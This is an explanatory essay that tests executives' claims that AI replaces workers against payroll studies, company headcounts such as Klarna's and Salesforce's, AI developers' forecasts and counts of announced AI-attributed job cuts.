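# Claims That AI Replaces Workers, Tested Against Labour-Market Evidence

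## How AI could reduce hiring and what evidence would show it

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, spread through offices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Executives at companies that build or buy it have since said that it lets them stop hiring or cut staff. There is good evidence that employers are hiring less in some jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs whose tasks AI could do or speed up, and that AI is part of the reason. But no good evidence shows that AI is replacing workers across the whole economy.

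In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow several million American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement. However, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap came mainly from weaker hiring. They call these findings descriptive, not causal.

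The best causal estimate is much narrower in scope. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms and estimated that adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after one year. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) The fall was concentrated in junior roles that consist largely of coding. Brookings, the Washington research institute, reviewed an earlier round of studies and judged the evidence on AI and the labour market inconclusive. That still seems right for the labour market as a whole, but it is now harder to defend for junior programming jobs.

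### Four claims that sound alike

"AI does the work now", "AI lets us hire fewer people", "AI is why we laid people off" and "AI will replace most of these jobs soon" are separate claims, though they can be mistaken for weaker and stronger versions of the same one. Each requires different evidence, and a company could prove one without providing evidence for the others.

The claim that AI does the work now is about tasks, and testing it requires measuring whether people can produce the same output, at the same quality, in fewer hours. The number of hours AI agents work does not measure this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the hours worked by interactive AI agents (systems that carry out work of many steps by themselves) outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.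 But an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of somebody's former job. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. If AI does reduce the human hours needed for the same work, a company may still keep all its employees and use the freed hours for something else.

When a company says AI lets it hire fewer people, it is talking about hires that never happened. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) quotes the finance chief of ServiceNow, a business-software company, who told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Reduced hiring with few layoffs was also the main pattern in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with people at 58 firms that use Claude. Neely reports that two-thirds of those firms were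 hiring less because of AI, and that only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the position. Checking such claims requires the hiring plan each firm would have had without AI, which usually only the firm knows and which may never have been written down. Anthropic was also interviewing its own customers, who had already decided that its product was worth paying for.

Meta and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have cited AI as a justification for layoffs, according to The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026). The number of people dismissed cannot show whether AI was the cause. Testing that claim requires knowing which tasks those people did, whether AI does those tasks now, and whether the company would have cut the jobs anyway. Brookings notes that it is more flattering for a chief executive to credit AI than to admit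 to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Blaming AI for cuts that would have happened regardless is called AI washing. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), observes that some companies appear to have cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, in which case AI led to the layoffs without taking over the workers' tasks.

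The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Solis words it in *The Companies That Win With AI Won’t Just Cut Costs*. SIEPR repeats it as half of white-collar jobs, without "entry-level", which is a far bigger claim, so the exact wording matters when checking a forecast. Employment figures from 2026 cannot prove or refute a prediction whose window runs to 2030 or later, but evidence on how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it can make the prediction more or less plausible. In July, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as straddling two positions, with its economist Peter McCrory seeing no disruption yet and Amodei expecting a severe one. They could both be right, since McCrory is describing the present and Amodei the future. Forecasters also change their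 minds. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reported that Microsoft's AI chief had become the latest AI leader to retreat from earlier remarks about automating white-collar work, though the retreat is no better as evidence than the remarks were.

### From tasks to jobs

Several steps lie between AI doing a task and a firm hiring fewer people. Economists often describe them with the task model, which *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) applied to automation in general. The model treats production as a set of tasks, and a firm assigns each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A job is a bundle of these tasks, so a machine can take over much of a job without eliminating it.

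When a technology takes over tasks from people, each unit of output needs less human work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect; applied to AI, it is task substitution. But firms adopt the technology because it lowers their costs, which allows them to cut prices. Customers then buy more, and the extra output requires more people for the tasks machines still cannot do. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, and this reinstatement effect increases demand for labour.

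An industry's total pay to workers equals the value of its output multiplied by labour's share of that value. If automation lowers the share from 60% to 54%, total pay holds steady only if the value of output rises by 11%. New tasks push the share back up. These forces need not balance. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's reading of industry data, they did not, and employment growth slowed over three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly.

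A tool that is only slightly cheaper than the worker can remove as many hours as a much cheaper one, but it leaves prices roughly where they were, so demand doesn't grow to employ the people it displaced. AI can also reduce hiring when it only complements workers, that is, makes them more productive at tasks they still do. Faster workers need fewer hours per unit of output, so if sales stay flat, the firm needs fewer workers.

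New tasks are the hardest part to observe because nobody can list them in advance. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, says that AI has created 13 new job categories there, including AI architects and AI solutions managers, and is pushing its headcount toward 3,000. The number of categories doesn't show how many people work in them. Neely reports that ten companies in Anthropic's interviews had hired more because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools. Some of that work may end once the tools are in place.

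### A firm of 100 people

A firm can use AI to shrink its workforce without layoffs by not replacing everyone who leaves, which economists call attrition. Suppose a firm has 100 staff, and in a normal year 15 resign or retire and are all replaced. If AI frees 12% of everyone's working hours (measured savings vary widely by task) and the firm produces no more than before, it needs only 88 people. After the usual 15 leave, 85 remain and the firm hires 3. Hiring has fallen by 80% and employment by 12%, with no layoffs.

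Growth in output changes the result quickly:

| Growth in output | Staff needed | Hires that year | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 3 | −80% |
| 5% | 92 | 7 | −53% |
| 10% | 97 | 12 | −20% |
| 14% | 100 | 15 | None |

Whether the firm can sell 14% more depends on how strongly its customers respond to price. If wages were its only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 12%, and that cut would have to raise sales by 14%. If wages were half its costs, the price would fall by only 6%, so customers would have to respond about twice as strongly. Both cases ignore the cost of the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand for its output is.

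The 80% fall in hiring would be temporary. With the same rate of leaving, the firm of 88 loses about 13 people in the second year and has to hire 13 to replace them. Hiring then stays 12% below its old level unless AI frees more hours each year. A collapse in hiring can therefore be a one-time adjustment to a fairly modest saving in hours. Layoffs begin only when the saving is larger than attrition can absorb. If AI had freed 20% of hours, the firm would have needed 80 people, and 5 would have lost their jobs.

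The firms Raymond and Dillon studied look much like this one. Before adopting Copilot, they hired an average of roughly 55 technical workers a quarter, and adoption is estimated to have reduced that to about 39. Separations, meaning jobs that end for any reason, did not change. These firms averaged some 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter amounted to less than 0.2% of the workforce, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount over the first year. Anyone looking only at layoffs or headcount would have missed the drop in hiring. Neely argues that firms might prefer this route for political reasons, because a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation and nobody is there to push back. A freeze affects people the firm has not yet hired, so a slowdown in hiring, whatever the cause, tends to hurt the young most.

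### Estimating what would have happened without AI

The effect of AI is easy to see in the example because the example specifies what the firm would have done without it. For a real firm, nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. A company that cut its hiring by 80% in 2023 may have done so because of AI, because interest rates had risen, or because orders had fallen.

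Researchers usually estimate AI's effect on employment with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in employment in jobs exposed to AI with the change in jobs much less exposed. For example, if employment in both groups is set to 100 before AI arrived and later stands at 94 in the exposed jobs and 102 in the others, the estimated effect of AI is −6 − 2 = −8. This assumes that, without AI, employment in the exposed jobs would also have risen to 102. Researchers measure exposure in several ways, which do not fully agree.

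The method assumes parallel trends, which means that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which applies the method to firms' productivity, names two main threats to this assumption. Exposed firms may already have been on a different path, or another shock, such as the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic, may have hit them harder at the same time. Both threats apply equally to jobs. If exposed jobs had already fallen behind by 3 points over an equally long period before AI, and would have kept falling behind at the same rate, then AI accounts for −5 of the −8.

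Researchers can test whether exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before AI arrived, as *Who Uses AI?* (2026) does. Similar earlier trends make the comparison more credible, but they don't prove that the occupations would have kept moving together without AI, because another shock could arrive in the same month.

Raymond and Dillon compared firms that eventually adopted Copilot with firms that never did, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The adopters' technical hiring came out 10.1% lower and their technical headcount 6.7% higher, so the same comparison could support a claim that AI reduces or increases demand for technical workers. Neither number is a sound estimate of AI's effect, because adopters had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom, which left them with more staff and a hiring rate that was bound to come down. The 29% estimate comes from a better comparison,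 between firms whose scheduled contract reviews with GitHub happened to fall earlier and firms whose reviews fell later.

### Relative and absolute decline

Difference-in-differences can give an estimate of −8 even if no jobs disappeared. If exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 104 while the others grew from 100 to 112, the estimate would again be −8. This is a relative decline, in which one group falls behind another while its own numbers hold steady or grow.

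The ADP payroll records contain both relative and absolute declines. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%, compared with about 6% for all jobs, so the decline was only relative. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three, so the decline was also absolute. The 19% gap comes from these last two figures. If both groups started at 100, the more exposed group would end at 89, which is 19% less than the other group's 110. The gap measures how far young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI.

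Even a sound comparison between groups can mislead about total employment. Suppose that without AI both groups would have fallen from 100 to 98, and that AI keeps 4 people out of exposed jobs, but they all find work in the other group. The exposed jobs end at 94 and the others at 102, as before, so the estimate is still −8, even though AI reduced employment in exposed jobs by only 4 and left total employment unchanged. Raymond and Dillon warn that this may apply to their own results, because applicants whom large adopting firms no longer hire may find other technical work or a job with a smaller employer. A comparison can also understate job losses if adopters win business from rivals who then shrink. A claim about the whole economy therefore needs figures for total employment and unemployment alongside any comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs.

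## Checking executives' statements against their companies' headcounts

Claims about one company are easier to check than claims about the economy, because most listed companies publish how many people they employ. Headcounts can be used to check whether a company made the changes its chief executive described, but not whether AI caused them. Klarna halved its workforce with very little hiring, much as it said, but a large part of the fall came before its AI assistant existed. Salesforce says AI let it cut thousands of support jobs, but it employed more people in total afterwards.

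### How to check one company

Checking an executive's statement starts with its exact words and tense. In 2023 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna, announced a hiring freeze for everyone except engineers. His words, quoted by Fortune (2024) in August 2024, were "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out". He was betting on what AI would do, so the statement needed no evidence. By December 2024 he was claiming a result, which does need evidence. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that Klarna had been able to stop hiring a year earlier, as it invested in AI that was doing the work of hundreds of staff. A prediction can't be checked until its date arrives, so it helps to write the date down.

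Executives can also have a commercial interest in saying that AI replaces workers. Salesforce sells Agentforce, software for building AI agents, so when its chief executive says that agents have taken over work at Salesforce, he is also advertising. The statement may still be true, since the maker of a product is often the first to use it well. Klarna doesn't sell AI, but it was preparing to sell shares and so had a reason to impress investors.

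The next step is to find headcount before and after the claim, counted the same way both times. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* gives 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, or 3,149 people including consultants, and an average of 3,336 over the year, also including consultants. Comparing one year's average with the next year's closing figure can show a change that didn't happen. Data aggregators also introduce errors. Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* (2026) lists 5,545 employees at the end of 2023, while Klarna's own filing lists 4,352. Using the aggregator's figure makes Klarna's staff reduction in 2024 38% instead of 21%.

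Headcounts can mislead when a company uses contractors or buys or sells businesses. A company that stops paying an outside call centre eliminates work without changing its own headcount. Buying a competitor can add thousands of employees without any hiring, and selling a division reduces headcount without any layoffs.

A company's careers page offers a quick check on a claim that it has stopped hiring. In December 2024, while Siemiatkowski was saying that Klarna had stopped hiring, TechCrunch found more than 50 open positions on Klarna's website. The company said it was still filling some essential roles, mainly in engineering. Postings are weak evidence of how many people a company is hiring, because one advertisement can stand for several hires or none, but they are good evidence against a claim that it is hiring no one.

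Comparing the fall in headcount with the rate at which staff normally leave also helps show whether a company has really frozen hiring, as its chief executive may claim. If 20% of staff leave every year and the company shrinks by 20%, it has hired nobody. If it shrinks by only 5%, it has replaced three-quarters of its leavers. The last check is what the same executive said a year or two later, since companies often qualify these claims after seeing the consequences.

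### Klarna

Klarna has claimed that an AI assistant does the work of hundreds of customer service agents, and that AI allowed the company to stop hiring. Press accounts tend to treat the two claims as one.

Klarna's assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, came into use in early 2024. That February, Klarna announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were about as satisfied as before, according to heise online's *Because of AI*. In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, raised the figure to 853 agents and put the saving at around $60 million (CXM, 2025). If that is an annual saving, it comes to about $70,000 per agent.

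These figures convert a number of conversations into a number of people, so they depend heavily on how long a person would have taken over each conversation. In its 2024 announcement, Klarna reported 2.3 million conversations in the first month. Divided among 700 agents working 160 hours each, that is one conversation every three minutes. But Klarna also said that customers had previously needed 11 minutes to get a problem resolved. If an agent had spent all 11 minutes on one customer, the same month would have required about 2,600 agents. Human agents often handle several chats at once, so 700 may be closer to the truth, but nobody can confirm it without knowing how many hours human agents worked before and after the launch.

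Klarna outsources its customer service, so the agents whose work Klarna's AI assistant took over were employed by other companies, and any jobs lost there would leave Klarna's headcount unchanged. Investors seem to have understood this at the time, because shares in Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, slumped after the February announcement. The slump is evidence of what investors feared, but it does not show that any jobs were lost. The claim has also changed in the retelling. The Polish headline of Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, means "Klarna dismissed 700 workers".

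The claim about hiring concerns Klarna's own staff. Banking Dive took the first three figures below from the filing Klarna made before selling shares. The last figure is from Klarna's annual report.

| End of year | Employees | Change on the year | What Klarna was saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | | |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | Hiring freeze, except for engineers |
| 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | Assistant does the work of 700 agents; hiring stopped a year ago |
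| 2025 | 2,795 | −18% | Assistant does the work of 853 agents; more human agents needed |

Siemiatkowski puts natural attrition at about 20% a year, so headcount declines of 18% to 21% mean that Klarna can have hired very few people. Klarna reports that 740 employees left during 2025. If it began the year with 3,422, it must have hired 113 people to end with 2,795. Another table in the same report puts the opening number at 3,367, which would mean 168 hires. Klarna therefore replaced between 15% and 23% of those who left, so "stopped hiring" was a modest exaggeration.

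The ages of the staff also fit a hiring freeze. The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39% in 2025, from 775 to 474, while the number aged 31 to 50 fell by 13%. Some of the drop in the younger group is due to ageing, because employees keep turning 31 and a company that hires almost nobody brings in few younger people to replace them.

It is much less clear that AI caused the decline. Klarna lost 2,732 employees between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and 1,175 of them (43%) had gone by the end of 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old and the assistant had not yet launched. Klarna also had other reasons to stay small. It had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, and its valuation fell from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion that summer. In 2024 it sold its checkout business, and any staff who went with it would also have left the headcount.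 In its share filing, Klarna itself credits both AI and "focusing on what really matters", which companies also did before AI.

The size of Klarna's fall in headcount depends on the starting date. Klarna measures a 49% fall from the end of 2022. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* measures a 50% fall from the beginning of 2022 and connects it to AI. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, starts from more than 7,000 employees, which would make the fall about 60%. An earlier starting date credits AI with layoffs made before the technology arrived.

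Klarna (2026) told investors that revenue had grown by 104% since the last quarter of 2022 while headcount halved, and that revenue per employee had risen 3.6 times to $1.24 million. Ordinary cost-cutting after overhiring might remove a quarter of the staff, but losing half while doubling sales is harder to explain without some change in how the work gets done. AI probably helped Klarna keep its hiring freeze going for so long, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall in headcount it accounts for.

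Revenue per employee is a poor guide to that share. Klarna has been making larger and longer loans, and its interest income rose by 29% in 2025. Interest on a bigger loan raises revenue per employee without anyone working faster, and the outsourced agents don't count as employees. Operating expenses fell by only 8% while the workforce halved, partly because pay rose. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that average pay rose by nearly 60%, while Munis puts the rise at nearly 50%. Half as many people earning 50% to 60% more would cut the wage bill by about a fifth to a quarter. Average pay also rises if the people who leave earn less than the people who stay, and Klarna says engineers make up a growing share of its staff. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows operating costs growing again, by 16% on the year, partly because of marketing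 around the football World Cup.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of its customer service had suffered. Klarna dropped the idea that customers would be content with the assistant alone, and began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. A Fortune headline described this as Klarna flipping "from AI-first to hiring people again". That was fair for customer service but misleading if applied to the whole company. Klarna's own headcount kept falling every quarter that year, from 3,225 in March to 3,098 in June, 2,907 in September and 2,795 in December, while the amount of work credited to the assistant rose.

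In February 2026, Munis reported Siemiatkowski's latest forecast, that Klarna will have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs. The forecast implies quite a lot of hiring, although it sounds like a continuation of the freeze. With 20% of staff leaving each year and no replacements, Klarna would drop below 2,000 before the end of 2027. To reach 2,000 only at the start of 2030, it would have to shrink by about 8% a year, which means replacing three out of every five people who leave, compared with fewer than one in four in 2025.

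### Salesforce

In December 2024, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said the company would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI had raised its engineers' productivity by more than 30%. In June 2026 he said much the same about the coming year, again citing a gain of more than 30%, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026).

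It is a little odd that Benioff was still citing a 30% gain eighteen months later. A gain of that size can explain why a company with growing work needs no more engineers for a year or two. If the work keeps growing, productivity has to keep rising for the explanation to hold, and an unchanged figure doesn't show that it has. Perhaps Benioff meant a second gain on top of the first, or perhaps he was repeating a number that had been well received. Salesforce would have to publish how it measures engineering productivity to settle this.

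The June statement did include a specific example. Salesforce had estimated that moving 33 API endpoints (the points at which other software connects to its own) to a new cloud architecture would take 231 days. A team using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, finished in 13. Engineers first defined the task, wrote rules for the agent and built reference versions for it to imitate. The agent then repeatedly wrote code, tested it and fixed what failed, while people reviewed the output. Salesforce says the result passed its tests and caused fewer incidents than a traditional migration would have.

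That is about 18 times faster than planned, but the 231 days were only an estimate, since nobody did the work by hand. Migrations also suit AI agents unusually well, because they consist of many similar changes with a known target and a test for each. An 18-fold gain on such work is compatible with a 30% gain overall. Suppose engineers spend a quarter of their time on work that AI makes 18 times faster, and AI does nothing for the rest. The same output then takes about 76% of the hours it used to, which is a productivity gain of roughly 30%. The migration shows that some engineering work has become much faster, but how many engineers Salesforce needs depends on how much of its work resembles the migration and how much more software it wants to build.

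Benioff has said that Salesforce's engineering headcount had been flat for two years and that new hiring went to sales. The company's total headcount is not enough to confirm or refute this. Job titles could also make the claim hard to check, because a company can keep the number of people who write its own products steady while hiring engineers under another title. In its annual report, Salesforce (2026) describes "Forward Deployed Engineers" who work inside customers' teams building AI agents for them.

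In September 2025 Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, or by about 44%, because AI agents meant it needed fewer people. He also said that some of those people had moved to other jobs at the company, so the reduction doesn't show how many people lost their jobs.

Salesforce's headcount rose 9% over the year in which Benioff announced those cuts, from 76,453 at the end of January 2025 to 83,334 at the end of January 2026. Much of that increase came from buying Informatica, a data-management company with roughly 5,000 employees, in November 2025. Without them, Salesforce grew by about 1,900 people, or 2.5%. The quarterly results from Salesforce (2026) include $388 million of Informatica's revenue. Salesforce's subscription and support revenue in the last quarter of that year was 13% higher than a year earlier,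 and some 4 points of that rise came from Informatica.

So Salesforce can truthfully say that it needs far fewer people in support, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI has shrunk the company, because total employment grew. It grew more slowly than sales, as one would expect if AI were saving labour, but also as one would expect of any large software company trying to raise its profit margins. The period covered by the June 2026 promise about engineers has not ended, and Salesforce's annual reports for the years ending in January 2027 and January 2028 will cover it.

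### IBM, Shopify, Duolingo, Amazon, Block and Box

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that he could see AI and automation replacing about 30% of some 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, or roughly 7,800 positions, and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for such roles. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople. The forecast runs until 2028 and could still come true, but the number he reported after two years was a small fraction of 7,800.

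In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees in a memo that teams asking for more staff must first show why AI could not do the work. This is a rule about requesting staff, not a claim that AI has replaced anyone. Most of the fall in Shopify's headcount came before the memo, though people can easily get the order wrong. The company had about 11,600 employees at the end of 2022 and about 8,300 a year later, after layoffs and the sale of its logistics business. By the end of 2024 it had about 8,100.

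Duolingo's claim was mainly about contractors. In the same month as Lütke's memo, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the language-learning company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle. After a public backlash, he wrote in May that he did not see AI replacing what employees do and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. Both statements can be true, because Duolingo could stop using contractors while its employee headcount kept rising. Its headcount therefore can't show whether AI replaced contractors.

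Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, many people thought his forecast was coming true. Within days, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed layers of management that had built up as Amazon grew. Chief executives rarely turn down a flattering explanation, so his account is more believable than most statements about the causes of layoffs, though it doesn't settle whether his June forecast will come true.

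Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made the most direct claim. In February 2026 its co-founder Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 workers, leaving just under 6,000, and said that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better", as The Irish Times (2026) reports. Although he used the present tense, this was a prediction, because the smaller team did not exist until he made the cut. Testing whether fewer than 6,000 people can do the work of 10,000 requires looking at Block's products and sales in the years after the announcement. Block was also still larger after the cut than at the end of 2019, when it had fewer than 4,000 employees.

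Unlike Dorsey, Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, says AI makes his company hire more. Box began 2026 with 2,900 employees and expects to pass 3,000 by the beginning of 2027, according to The News International. Levie says Box needs people to build and sell its AI products. He also says AI makes some work affordable that previously wasn't, so Box now hires "one or two to do the work of 10" in markets it used to leave alone. Box is hiring software engineers as fast as before, he says, because each can now build more that customers will pay for.

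But adding 100 people to a staff of 2,900 is growth of only 3.4%, and Box's revenue was growing by 11%. If both rates hold for a year, Box will need about 7% fewer employees for each dollar of revenue. ServiceNow's finance chief, who told investors that AI allowed his company to hire fewer people, could say the same of Box. Levie compares headcount with last year's, while ServiceNow compares it with what the company would have needed without AI. This difference may explain much of the apparent disagreement between executives about AI and hiring. Stephan Meier, a professor of business strategy at Columbia, doubts that growth like Box's will offset AI-related job losses elsewhere.

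### Why executives credit AI, and whether investors reward it

Layoffs usually suggest that a company is short of customers or money. If the chief executive attributes them to AI, they suggest that the company can produce as much at lower cost, and shareholders will pay more for a company whose profits they expect to grow. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that many AI-related cuts were attempts to "impress" investors. He had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, similarly suspects that chief executives use AI to justify cuts they want to make for shareholders, as she told Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

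Software companies had a particular reason to link job cuts to AI in 2026. Investors had sold their shares heavily in what the Financial Times describes as an AI-driven sell-off, and several of the companies were trying to shift towards the technology. Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", and Autodesk said it was redirecting money towards AI as it cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales. Neither company claims that AI is doing the work of the people who left. Oracle cut 21,000 jobs during the year, which the Financial Times also attributes to increased investment in AI. One former Oracle employee described pressure to use AI and thought the company was training it to replace her, which would be task substitution, but we can't tell from her account alone how many of the 21,000 lost their jobs that way.

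Klarna had an even more obvious audience in stock-market investors. Fintech Takes notes that savings from AI, especially in customer service and marketing, formed a large part of its pitch to them. Klarna sold shares at $40 in September 2025. Whether or not the AI pitch helped the sale, it didn't keep the price up afterwards. The shares had fallen about 59% by February 2026 and closed at $13.36 on 8 April, two-thirds below the offer price. Investors had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy, including a net loss for 2025 and rising credit losses.

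The Financial Times looked at share prices after companies announced AI-related job cuts. Shares in some companies, including Block and the network-equipment maker Cisco, rose sharply. But fewer than half of the announcements in the previous year led to a rise the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that mentioning AI reliably lifts a share price, but weaker evidence that investors punish companies for it. Many of these companies were software firms in the middle of a sell-off, and their shares might have trailed the index anyway. Companies that cut thousands of jobs also tend to have problems that investors are still discovering. A fairer test would compare companies that blamed AI with similar companies that made similar cuts in the same months but gave other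 reasons. If both groups did equally badly, the mention of AI would have made no difference. Even if mentioning AI doesn't lift share prices, executives who saw what happened to Block's shares may still expect it to.

Executives also address employees and the public. Siemiatkowski persuaded his employees to accept the shrinking workforce by promising them a share of any productivity gains in their pay. He also says that other technology executives are not frank about job losses because they fear a backlash. If he is right, some companies overstate AI's effect on jobs to shareholders and understate it in public.

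### The AI developers' forecasts

Companies that build AI make claims about other companies' workers, and these claims can't be checked against any single company's headcount. In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%.

Amodei's unemployment figure is easier to check than his figure for lost jobs. No statistical office counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so even in 2030 people will be able to argue about whether half of them have gone. Governments do publish unemployment rates every month. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean around 17 million out of work, which would be obvious. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so if unemployment never reaches 10%, he can say that he described a risk and that society avoided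 it. That wouldn't be unreasonable, since he presented the forecast as a warning, but it makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute.

His forecast covers the period from May 2026 to May 2030. Nothing like it had happened by May 2026, and in July new weekly claims for unemployment benefit in the United States fell to their lowest level since 1969. The fastest version of the forecast, in which the damage takes a single year, has therefore failed. The slower versions could still prove correct. Goldman Sachs, whose economists told clients in November that no wave of AI layoffs had yet appeared, expects displacement to have a larger effect in the years after 2027.

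Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, set a much shorter deadline. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers, including lawyers and accountants, in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The claim is about tasks, so it could come true with every accountant still employed, at least for a while. In June, however, Mousicos reported that he had clarified his statement and now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks instead of replacing their roles altogether. This changes his prediction from substitution to something close to complementing, because AI can't help a worker with a task it has fully automated.

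In May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off". This is the only case in which the head of a leading AI company has compared his own expectation with what happened and found it wrong. He was talking about timing, though, and the job losses he expected could still come later.

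Mousicos lists Amodei among those who had retreated, also in May. That doesn't fit well with Fortune's July account, in which he still expected severe disruption. In the same article, Mousicos writes that Amodei predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, which is at least twice what he said and leaves out "entry-level". Secondhand reports of forecasts, and of their withdrawal, are about as unreliable as the headline that said Klarna had dismissed 700 people.

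The softer tone of May and June has at least two possible explanations. The developers may have looked at the employment figures and changed their minds, as Altman says he did. They may also have wanted to sound reassuring because predictions of mass unemployment could make it harder to get permission to build data centres. Cameron describes growing opposition to AI during 2026, partly caused by fears about jobs, that made data centres an issue in the midterm elections. By J.P. Morgan's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them went against development. The earlier, alarming forecasts had also suited the companies commercially, since they implied a product able to do half of office work.

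In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI who was then working at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it had then. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do other work, and the number of scans kept growing. Hinton's main mistake was to assume that AI able to read scans would replace radiologists. Amodei's forecast also relies on AI's ability to do tasks leading to job losses, but the AI systems it concerns can do far more of a job's tasks than the ones Hinton had in mind.

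## Counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI

To measure AI layoffs across the country, most American news reports use a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. By its count, employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of the total. But the count relies on employers' explanations, which may be wrong, and it includes cuts that AI didn't cause. It also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, where the evidence for an effect of AI is strongest.

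### What Challenger counts

Each month Challenger counts the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and the employer's stated reason. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321 cuts. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which takes its figures from Challenger's full report for the month. The figures through July come from the same outlet's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and subtraction gives those for August to October.

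| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

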